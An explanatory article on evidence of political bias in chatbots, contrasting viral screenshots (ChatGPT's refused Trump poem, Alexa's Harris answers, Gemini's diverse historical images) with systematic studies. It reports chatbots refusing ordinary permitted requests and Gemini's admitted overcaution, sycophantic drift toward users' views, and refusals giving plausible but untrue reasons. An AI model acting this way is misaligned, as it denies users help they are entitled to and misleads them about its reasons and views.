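# Viral screenshots and systematic studies as evidence of political bias in chatbots

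## How a chatbot's answer can come to have a political slant

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a statistical model trained to produce text, to which a company adds instructions, filters, search tools and settings. The best known chatbots are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI). ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2026 more than 900 million people were using it every week.

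Complaints that chatbots favour one political side are almost as old as ChatGPT. Screenshots helped to spread three especially well-known cases: ChatGPT's refusal in early 2023 to praise Donald Trump in verse, Gemini's images of historical figures in February 2024, and Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Over the same years, researchers have looked for political slant in the same systems by sending them large numbers of requests and scoring the replies. Political slant here means a tendency of a chatbot's outputs to favour one side in position, coverage, tone or willingness to help.

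### The steps behind one answer

Suppose a user types: "Argue that gun control is good." Some of what shapes the reply happened months earlier, in training.

A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large collections of text. If those collections contain more writing in favour of gun control than against it, the model gets more training on arguments in favour. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training sets of three open models and used other language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Political documents made up only about 5 per cent of the text used in first training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by 1.66 to 1 at the low end and by more than 6 to 1 in a set used for later training.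 Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88, and most models showed the pattern before any later training. The correlation is strong but covers few issues, and it does not prove that the text caused the stances. The companies behind the big commercial chatbots do not release the text needed to repeat the count on their models.

A model fresh from this stage is a poor assistant. If a user asks for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers fix this in post-training. They show the model example requests paired with good answers, then have people rank several answers to the same request, and train the model further to produce the sort of answer that ranks high. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that this involves a lot of judgement,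 because somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and how to treat a user who disagrees. A rater who finds one side's essays on guns distasteful will rank them lower, perhaps without noticing. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users.

Companies write rules for this stage. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda, though developers and users may override most of the document's defaults. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. It is uncertain how deeply such training changes a model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares the first-stage and post-trained versions of one small open model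 from Meta, argues that post-training changes surface behavior but leaves a partisan structure underneath.

The next influence is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation. In the prompt dated 24 July 2026 in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a passage on even-handedness tells the model to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, and to finish with opposing views or disputes over the evidence. A user of the Claude app who asks for the gun-control essay should get an argument in favour with a counter-argument at the end. An operator could just as easily write a prompt that favours one side, and could change it in minutes without retraining the model.

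Users rarely know a chatbot's full instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search off, but not the versions used with search on. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about this in September 2026, it described further unpublished blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and web search. This is a model's account of its own instructions, but it is consistent with what Anthropic says.

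A chatbot can answer the same question differently depending on what the user said earlier, because the model receives the conversation so far, and may receive stored notes about the user, along with the new request. Timoneda tested this effect in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which otherwise identical users revealed different political views before asking the same question. On abortion, OpenAI's model moved towards whatever the user believed, and Google's open model Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, and almost never with anyone else.

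If the chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves also become part of the input, so a search that returns mostly one side's articles can tilt an otherwise balanced reply. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) leaves web search out of its measurements because retrieval and the choice of sources are separate systems. A classifier may also block a request before the model receives it, or pass it to a different model. Some products, especially image generators, rewrite a short request into a longer one, so the model works from words the user never typed. A final filter may alter or withhold the finished answer.

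Even with all of this fixed, two identical requests can get different replies. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Suppose only two openings are possible, one that begins the gun-control essay and one that begins an apology, and the essay's score is higher by 3. At a temperature of 1 the apology comes up about once in 21 tries, and at 0.5 about once in 400. The first few words matter a good deal, because the model continues from whatever it has already produced: a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Slant can enter here by luck. As Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, observe, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased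 in a particular reply.

Outsiders see only the end of this process. Timoneda's conclusion is that they usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

### The app and the programming interface

Most researchers use the application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model, instead of typing into the app. The API is cheap and fast, and it lets them control settings such as temperature. But it leaves out much of what the previous steps describe, including the app's system prompt, its memory and some of its filters. Timoneda used the API for the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models, so the abortion results above describe those models without the instructions they get in the app.

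A system prompt can change how a chatbot handles political requests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent Claude Opus 4.7 the same requests about opposed political subjects through the API, first without a system prompt and then with Anthropic's public one. The prompt raised the score for consistent tone from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent but lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent, so whether it improved the model's answers depends on which measure is used.

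Even with the published prompt added, the API can still answer differently from the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to the API and app versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each, in fresh sessions with memory off. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. It was also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time, against 94.8 per cent in the apps. When the team added system prompts that had circulated publicly, the API became about as variable as the apps, but the typical gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. On a test of social bias, one OpenAI model scored higher than another through the API but lower in the app. The team could not confirm that the app and API were running the same model,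 so a difference in models may explain part of the gap.

The direction of the gap between app and API varies by model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that three of four models flattered users more in the app than through the API. The fourth, the Chinese model DeepSeek, did the opposite, siding with users on moral questions 82.3 per cent of the time through the API and 43.0 per cent in the app. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a version of Grok consistently endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim through the API but, under the same model name, mostly scored it zero on the web. An earlier round had found the two nearly identical. Companies also update models without announcement, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes, so a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Apart from Phan and colleagues' test, none of these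 comparisons measured political slant, but they make it risky to assume that a political score from an API holds for the app, or that an odd reply in the app came from the model alone.

### Five things called political bias

In the plainest sense, an answer has a political slant when the chatbot takes a position, such as saying yes when asked whether the state should restrict gun ownership. Researchers often turn such answers into scores, which can mislead. Timoneda gives the example of a 0-to-10 scale for abortion. A system that declines every question, one that gives everybody the same balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear could all average 5.

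A reply can also take no position and still cover only one side. OpenAI points out that emphasis and omission can slant an answer even when every fact in it is correct. Whether this is a fault depends on the request. A one-sided answer is appropriate if someone asks for the case for gun control, but not if they ask what the evidence shows.

Unequal treatment of matched requests, which differ only in the politician, party or side they name, is harder to spot because it shows only when two replies are compared. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for harsh criticism of Christianity and of Islam, and received replies that might each seem reasonable on their own. For Christianity, the model listed ten harms and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and instead criticized particular laws, movements and interpretations.

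That example is close to unequal refusal, where a chatbot helps one side and refuses the other. Refusing both sides may be unhelpful, but it is not unequal. Unequal refusal need not follow party lines. Timoneda cites work by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 per cent in English.

Finally, a chatbot can make a factual error that favours one side, such as inventing a statistic that makes gun laws look more effective than they are. Chatbots make many mistakes, so one wrong figure may not be a sign of bias, but repeated errors that favour the same side suggest a slant.

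A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model gives comparable help with opposed requests, and GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent. It scored 38 on their own test of tone, which looks for differences in caveats, loaded words and the assignment of blame between two matched replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 and 40.5. The two tests use different requests and different scoring, so their scores can't be compared directly. GPT-5.5 also graded the tone test, though the ranking of models held up under other graders. Still, a model can clearly give both sides a full essay but write the two in different tones. The reverse also happens when a model hedges everything, so that it sounds equally cautious about both sides and helps neither.

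### Why neutrality is disputed

All five meanings assume some idea of what an unbiased answer would be. Fisher and colleagues argue that no such answer exists. Moderation is a political position too, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. For example, a chatbot could give each side of the gun debate equal space and still move more readers one way than the other.

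Slant is hardest to judge when one side's position is also the established finding. Timoneda set the target for abortion near the middle of the scale, but for climate change at the very top, because the evidence that warming is serious and caused by humans is strong. In American politics that answer also sounds left-wing. Anyone who treats the midpoint as neutral will therefore mark a correct answer as biased, while anyone who scores for accuracy will mark the midpoint as false balance, which Phan and colleagues count as a form of slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, on collections of true and false statements, and the resulting models tended to lean left. This could be because of which true statements the collections happened to include, or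 because accurate and left-leaning statements overlap on the chosen topics, and the finding alone does not separate the two.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose that companies approximate it by, for example, refusing to answer, setting out all reasonable views, or openly labelling an answer's bias. That seems right, because even if perfect neutrality is out of reach, three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other is still unequal help. But people can dispute such comparisons, because somebody has to decide which subjects are equivalent. Phan and colleagues' list pairs socialism with capitalism, which few would question, but it also pairs empathy with logic, which is more debatable.

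### Selected outputs and planned samples

The two main kinds of evidence about a chatbot's politics are viral screenshots and systematic studies. A screenshot shows one striking reply that somebody chose to post, but not how many other replies that person, or anyone else, received and did not post. In a systematic study, researchers decide in advance which requests to send, how often to repeat them and how to score the replies. They then report all the replies, so readers can see both the number of failures and the total.

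In April 2023, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave ChatGPT pairs of opposing political statements and told it to say only whether the facts supported each one. Their report, *The politics of AI*, describes many pairs with consistent, left-leaning answers. For example, ChatGPT supported the statement that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and did not support its opposite. But it supported neither the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy nor the statement that it would be bad. When asked repeatedly whether prosecutors should pursue shoplifters, the version running on GPT-4 sometimes supported the idea and sometimes did not. The researchers also checked a claim then circulating on Twitter about a poem.

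## ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem praising Trump

At least two posts on Twitter spread the claim that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden, then the US president, but not one praising Donald Trump. In one, which Fox News described, a user called Echo Chamber asked for a poem "admiring Donald Trump" and got a refusal, then asked for one about Biden and got it. The other, from the start of February 2023, showed a request for a poem about Trump's positive attributes. It drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. Elon Musk, who by then ran Twitter and had co-founded OpenAI before cutting ties with it, called the result "a serious concern".

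The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the company was trying to make the default settings more neutral, and that this was "harder than it sounds". People who worked at OpenAI told Semafor that its researchers had been noticing such replies for months. The researchers called them "refusals" that should have been answers, and did not know what caused them.

### The wording of the refusals

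Other people tried the same thing, and the refusals they published gave conflicting reasons. Out of six, four gave a reason that would rule out a poem about Biden too:

- The reply in the 29-million-view post, which Guynn (2023) quotes in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, was that ChatGPT was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content.
- Echo Chamber's refusal stated that ChatGPT could not have "opinions or feelings about any specific person".
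- The one in Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* also disclaimed personal opinions, but offered a poem that "objectively describes Mr. Trump's impact and legacy".
- The broadest appears in The College Fix's *ChatGPT or Chat SOS?*: ChatGPT could not admire or criticize "any political figure or any individual for that matter". Less than a minute later, the same user had five stanzas admiring Biden.

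Only two refusals included a reason specific to Trump. In AllSides' *Biased AI?*, ChatGPT declined to praise people associated with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". AllSides, which rates the political leanings of news outlets, objected that this also described Biden, who was then under investigation over classified documents. A user in *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, received a harsher refusal that mentioned hate speech and "divisive or harmful actions".

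The chatbot's explanations are poor evidence of why it refused. Once a reply has opened with an apology, the reason that follows has to be plausible but not necessarily true. The chatbot cannot have been following a ban on praising any individual if it praised someone in response to the next request. Someone who saw only the AllSides screenshot might conclude that OpenAI had put Trump on a list of divisive people, while someone who saw only Echo Chamber's might conclude that the chatbot avoided giving opinions about anyone.

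### Rule or side effect

Some critics thought the bias was deliberate. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" ChatGPT towards left-wing ideology. The commentator Alexander Zubatov told Semafor that some of the disclaimers looked "hard coded".

Semafor's sources denied that OpenAI had ever made a rule, or done any training, specifically to avoid Trump. Semafor suggested that the model could have learned to treat his name as a warning sign, because the people who rated answers during training would have marked down inflammatory ones, and a lot of the writing about Trump on the internet is inflammatory. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, and the denial came from unnamed people at the company under criticism.

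The variety of the refusals is also evidence against a stored message, which would normally use the same wording each time. Biased ratings could still have produced the pattern without anyone writing a rule. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn that ChatGPT was trained to avoid politically charged topics. If so, the Trump refusal was the expected behaviour and the Biden poem was the exception. An instruction that never mentions a party can still have uneven effects if the model classes one politician as controversial and the other as merely the president.

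On 16 February OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The company conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have accepted, called political biases "bugs, not features", and promised its human reviewers clearer instructions on controversial figures. It also released part of the existing instructions, a three-page document that SiliconANGLE (2023) dates to July 2022. In one example from the document, a user wants an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the chatbot should supply "without qualifiers".

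That instruction did not match the responses users were getting. Fox Business had confirmed another viral claim, that ChatGPT refused to write a ten-paragraph argument for fossil fuels. When Boucher (2023) tried the example from the document, ChatGPT supplied arguments, but only after a disclaimer about not taking positions. The written policy supports OpenAI's claim that it had not intended such refusals, but it did little to guarantee how the chatbot would behave.

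### Who repeated the test

Several people repeated the request with different wording, and not all of them got a refusal. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reported the refusal on 31 January. Three days later, Thapa (2023) published part of a ChatGPT poem about Trump in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* and wrote that the problem had been fixed. Later refusals show that it had not been fixed for everyone.

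| When, in 2023 | Who asked | Request | Result for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | AllSides | Poem admiring him | Refusal |
| 31 January | Snopes | Poem admiring him | Refusal |
| 3 February | Thapa | Poem, exact wording not given | Poem |
| February | Fox Business | Poem admiring him | Refusal |
| After 17 February | The College Fix | Poem admiring him | Refusal |
| Mid-April | Brookings | Poem about him | Refusal |
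| Early May | Brookings | Poem about him | Poem |

These repetitions make it very unlikely that the original screenshots were forgeries. They also make it unlikely that the result depended on one user's earlier conversations, because the AllSides editor opened a new account for the test. A repetition could also fail to confirm a report, as when Fox Business checked a *Daily Mail* report that ChatGPT defined a woman by gender identity and got a different answer, which included the words "an adult human female".

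Some apparent repetitions were probably the same outputs being recirculated. The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* describes a broadcast that showed the Trump refusal and the Biden poem. The refusal had the same wording as the one in Echo Chamber, and the poem had the same opening as the one in Fox Business. Brookings found that repeated requests for a poem about the same famous person produced different poems, so two separate tests would be unlikely to share those lines.

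How often ChatGPT refused is unknown. AllSides, Fox Business, The College Fix and Brookings all report a result for the poem without saying how many times they asked. People who got a poem had little reason to post it, so these reports could fit a chatbot that refused nine times in ten or one that refused half the time. The Daily Beast, however, mentions commentators who got a poem by rewording the request. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is ChatGPT ‘woke’?*, a user who was refused pointed out that a poem is fiction and then received one praising Trump.

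It is also unclear when the refusals stopped. Brookings saw a refusal in mid-April and a poem in early May. Two checks are too few to tell whether OpenAI changed the model in between or ChatGPT was refusing only some of the time on both dates.

### Verse about other politicians

Comparing Trump with Biden does not isolate the effect of party, because the two men differ in other ways. Biden was in office and Trump was not, and Trump had attracted far more hostile writing. AllSides acknowledged that it could learn little from two names and tried a few more, but still could not tell where ChatGPT drew the line. Thapa got admiring poems about Narendra Modi, Rahul Gandhi, Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, so divisiveness alone did not prevent praise. Thapa also got a poem about Trump, but it was more reserved and described his legacy as "a subject of debate".

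The largest early test of this kind used limericks. Robert McGee, an accounting professor, noticed that ChatGPT seemed to write kind ones about liberals and unkind ones about conservatives, and expanded the sample to 80. According to Card's *ChatGPT Hobbyists*, McGee asked for "an Irish Limerick" using the name of each of 14 people, then rated each result positive, negative or neutral. All ten about Trump were negative and all ten about Biden were positive. McGee (2023) concluded in *Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?* that the program was biased in at least some cases.

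If the three labels were equally likely, as McGee assumed, the chance of ten negative limericks about Trump in a row would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, so luck does not explain the result. But this calculation covers only Trump, and all five limericks about the conservative television host Greg Gutfeld were positive. Most of McGee's liberals were politicians, while most of the conservatives were pundits and entertainers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of party from that of profession. Card also points out that McGee alone scored the limericks, though he printed them all so that others could rescore them, which is an improvement on a screenshot. The study also shows that ChatGPT wrote verse about Trump in the same month that it was refusing to praise him.

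A year later, in February 2024, Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem on why the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, was the best politician in the country. Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won’t Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* reports that its writer made the same request and got a poem. Seven minutes after the testimony, Stacey Plaskett, the panel's senior Democrat, submitted a poem praising Jordan, and she later added poems about ten more Republicans. The subcommittee's published record attributes the Jordan poem to ChatGPT 3.5. Lukianoff did not name a version, so both sides may have reported accurately what they saw. Plaskett's poems show that ChatGPT did not refuse every request to praise a Republican, but they have the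 same weakness as the previous year's screenshots, because a politician trying to rebut a witness would not submit refusals. Measuring whether ChatGPT treats the parties differently requires matched requests about many politicians, with every reply counted, as later studies have done.

### Alexa in September 2024

On 3 September 2024, a video on X showed a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Trump. Alexa declined to promote "a specific political party or a specific candidate". When she asked about Kamala Harris, it listed reasons to vote for her. Other users got the same result, and KENS 5's *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump* confirmed the difference. Trump's spokesman accused Amazon of election interference.

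This time there was a detailed explanation, which Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* attributes to a person familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. Amazon had written manual overrides (fixed refusals that replace Alexa's usual answer) for questions about voting for Trump or Biden, but had not added one for Harris after Biden withdrew in July. Internal documents in The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) link the pro-Harris answers to a language model that Amazon had added the previous year to make Alexa more accurate. Amazon blocked the answers within two hours of the video's appearance.

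The unequal treatment was real, but if this account is right, it came from a gap in a list, and the woman would have got two refusals if she had asked about Trump and Biden. Alexa's answers also varied by device. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* reports that an Echo Show, tested before the fix, gave no reasons to vote for either candidate and answered the Trump question with the date of the 2020 election.

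Amazon also counted the requests. In the 43 days before the video, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. At most 225 requests, about five a day, could therefore have produced a pro-Harris answer, while the video reached millions of people. According to the same source, Amazon had not written the override because there were so few requests about Harris.

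### The Missouri letters and two cases from 2026

The conservative group MRC Free Speech America made a different kind of request, asking six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst by their record on antisemitism. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) lists the chatbots as Gemini, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Copilot, Grok and DeepSeek. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about the request, demanding internal records and suggesting that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law.

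Bailey's documents are inconsistent about which chatbots put Trump last. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) writes that three of the six chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, put Trump last and that one refused. But the Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. Neither document mentions repeated trials.

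The ranking is also harder to interpret than the poems, because replies to requests for praise of two politicians can be compared directly, while a ranking has to put somebody last. Bailey considered the right answer obvious, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. According to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*, the chatbots had cited the word "shylock", an antisemitic term for a moneylender, and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Deciding which of these should weigh more is a political judgement, so a low ranking alone does not show that a company distorted the facts. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no explanation like Amazon's at the time, and either declined to comment or did not respond to Platformer for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Two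 law professors told Platformer that the First Amendment protected the companies.

The chatbot that the US government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026 changed its answers much faster than ChatGPT did in the poem case. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering some political questions. This led to speculation that the administration had intervened, although the chatbot still contradicted other claims by Trump. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found on 30 September that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals. Genuine screenshots from those two days could therefore show opposite behaviour.

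Democrats have complaints too. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, a campaign volunteer's account of many hours with ChatGPT, Labandibar (2026) says the chatbot offered a "neutral side-by-side comparison" of the candidates in Ohio's 7th congressional district. The comparison described the incumbent's record in Congress, then pointed out that the challenger had none. Labandibar sees a disadvantage for Democratic challengers, but the same approach would help Democratic incumbents. Determining whether ChatGPT's comparisons favor Republicans or incumbents would require asking about districts held by Democrats as well.

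## Gemini's images of historical figures in February 2024

A year after the Trump poem, Google's chatbot caused a similar row with its pictures. Google admitted the fault within days and partly explained it, so this case involves less guesswork than ChatGPT's refusals.

In early February 2024 Google gave Gemini, formerly called Bard, the ability to make images, including images of people. In the week of 19 February a former Google employee complained on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. The post showed requests for a Swedish woman and an American woman that returned mostly or only people of colour. Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that right-wing accounts then began asking for images of historical figures.

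The Washington Post described results posted by an account called End of Wokeness. When asked for a portrait of a Founding Father of America, Gemini generated images of four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin. When asked for a pope, it generated images of an Indian woman and a Black man. In another widely shared example, a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the posts further.

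On Wednesday 21 February Google conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark" on historical images. The next day it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people, and on 23 February senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to a leaked memo that Fortune (2024) quoted.

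### What reporters got from similar requests

Google's admission confirms that the screenshots were genuine, but nobody outside the company knows how often Gemini produced such images. A Washington Post reporter who tried the feature before the pause asked for images of a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer and a gay couple, and got white people. Those results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Gemini would not show white people at all.

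Robertson's results were mixed. On 21 February, a request for the Founding Fathers returned groups of almost exclusively white men, the opposite of what the viral image showed. A request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what appeared to be women of colour and an Asian American man, although the first woman did not serve in the Senate until 1922. Google had said that day that it was working on a fix, so Gemini may have changed between the viral post and Robertson's test. Gemini may also have given different results each time, or responded differently to "a Founding Father" and "the Founding Fathers".

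Some of the images were more inaccurate than others. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but the Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered contenders were Black. No single image of "an American woman" can be inaccurate on race, so a complaint about those results has to be about proportions across many images.

### Google's two causes

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. The first was in how Google had tuned the feature. Because its users live all over the world, the company wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to return a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan wrote that requests for a specific type of person, such as a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting should have returned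 what the user asked for.

The second fault was excessive caution. Over time, the model had begun to treat harmless requests as sensitive and refuse them. The first fault cannot explain these refusals, because a feature that adds variety should still produce a picture. Robertson could not get a picture of an American president from the 1800s, and a colleague could not get one of Vikings. Robertson's request for German soldiers of the Nazi period failed on a desktop computer, but a colleague's similar request worked in the mobile app and produced the same kind of image as the viral posts. Google might have had reason to block Nazi soldiers, but it is hard to see a nineteenth-century president as a sensitive subject.

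Raghavan also wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group. The post included no figures for how often either fault occurred and no details of the tuning.

### How a hidden rewrite could produce these images

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a former co-lead of Google's work on AI ethics, suggested two possible mechanisms to the Post. Google might have been adding words to requests without telling the users, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have made more images than it displayed, say ten, and favored those with darker-skinned people when selecting the four to show.

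Under the first mechanism, when a user asked for a portrait of a Founding Father, the software would add an ethnic term before sending the request to Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature. The term might be chosen at random and differ for each picture. Imagen 2 would process the added word as if the user had typed it, so if the term were "Asian", it would draw an Asian Founding Father. Adding a term is harmless when the subject is a chef, but the software would do the same for a Founding Father unless something checked the subject first.

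Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reached the same conclusion as Mitchell's first suggestion, partly because OpenAI had added hidden terms such as "Black" and "female" to image requests since July 2022. It also mentioned a user on X who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. That is weak evidence, like ChatGPT's stated reasons for refusing the Trump poem. Robertson's screenshot is better evidence because it shows Gemini introducing its pictures as "diverse" senators when the request did not include that word.

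Hidden rewriting is a more likely explanation for the viral images than re-ranking. Re-ranking can only promote pictures that the model has already made, and a model given only the words "Founding Father" would probably rarely draw a man in a Native American headdress. However, Google's post confirms only that the company tuned the feature to show a range of people.

With OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, outsiders could read the rewritten requests. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked it for "a group of rich people", and the rewritten request began with "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten request did not mention diversity, and the images showed little of it. If Gemini's rewriting was as sensitive to wording, two people could have asked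 for nearly the same thing and got very different pictures.

### The problem behind the tuning

Developers train image models on pictures and captions from the internet, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the models tend to reproduce the most common association with a word. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and every image showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The expanded requests did not mention ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model must have supplied those traits.

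Left alone, these models follow stereotypes that show white men in offices and people of colour receiving benefits, so they sometimes show too few white people. The Post had earlier found that Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, showed only non-white people when prompted for a person receiving social services, although 63 per cent of Americans on food stamps were white.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* noted that a chatbot usually does not know who is asking or what sort of person the user has in mind, so showing several kinds of people raises the chance that one will suit. Baum and Villasenor mention that Meta's image generator, like Google's, drew criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers.

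By 2026 a Google image model was over-representing white people instead. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared images from three models with US census data. Each model made 100 images for each of 150 requests, which named an occupation, a place or a surname, for a total of 45,000 images. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied. The study tested a fast, cheap version of the model rather than the Gemini app, and another Google model judged the race of each face, so the results do not describe what Gemini users see. They do show that Google's image models do not consistently leave white people out.

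### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, set out to measure the kind of fault the Gemini screenshots showed. They compiled 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o use Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders each group had included. Two people checked a sample of 130 labels and found about 93 per cent correct.

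The team then asked DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion for pictures of each group, with and without one of two added diversity instructions. One asked for people from diverse groups, and the other stated that anyone could hold the role regardless of race or gender. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories and two genders.

One score is the share of categories on which the picture and the historical record agree, in that the category is either present in both or absent from both. Another measures surplus diversity:

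surplus = (categories in the picture − categories in the record) / categories possible,

averaged over all pictures. A score of zero means the right amount of diversity, though not necessarily the right groups. DALL-E 3's results for race were:

| Added to the request | Agreement with the record | Surplus diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Ask for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 28.4% |
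| State that race does not matter for the role | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Ask for diverse groups, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| State that race does not matter, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% |

With seven categories, a surplus of 19 per cent means that the average picture had about 1.3 racial groups too many without diversity instructions, and about 2.1 with them. DALL-E 3's rewriting of prompts may have contributed to the 1.3 figure, but Stable Diffusion's agreement with the historical record was about as low, at 63.7 per cent. Image models were therefore already poor at historical detail, and the instructions made them worse.

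The paper's more dramatic headline figure is a 182 per cent increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. This is the average of two relative increases in DALL-E 3's surplus, about 57 per cent for race and 307 per cent for gender. The gender increase is so large because the surplus started at only 5.2 per cent. The paper also lists identical scores for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures under one of the gender instructions, which looks like a copying error. Any error probably makes little difference to the conclusion, because DALL-E 3's surplus was almost the same under the other gender instruction, but the race results are safer to rely on.

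Errors in the labels and in the classification of faces could affect every row of the table, but they matter less for comparisons between rows because the events and the software were the same throughout. With the instructions, diversity increased in 54.7 per cent of cases in the race tests, and accuracy fell in 63.8 per cent of those, so roughly a third of all cases became both more diverse and less accurate.

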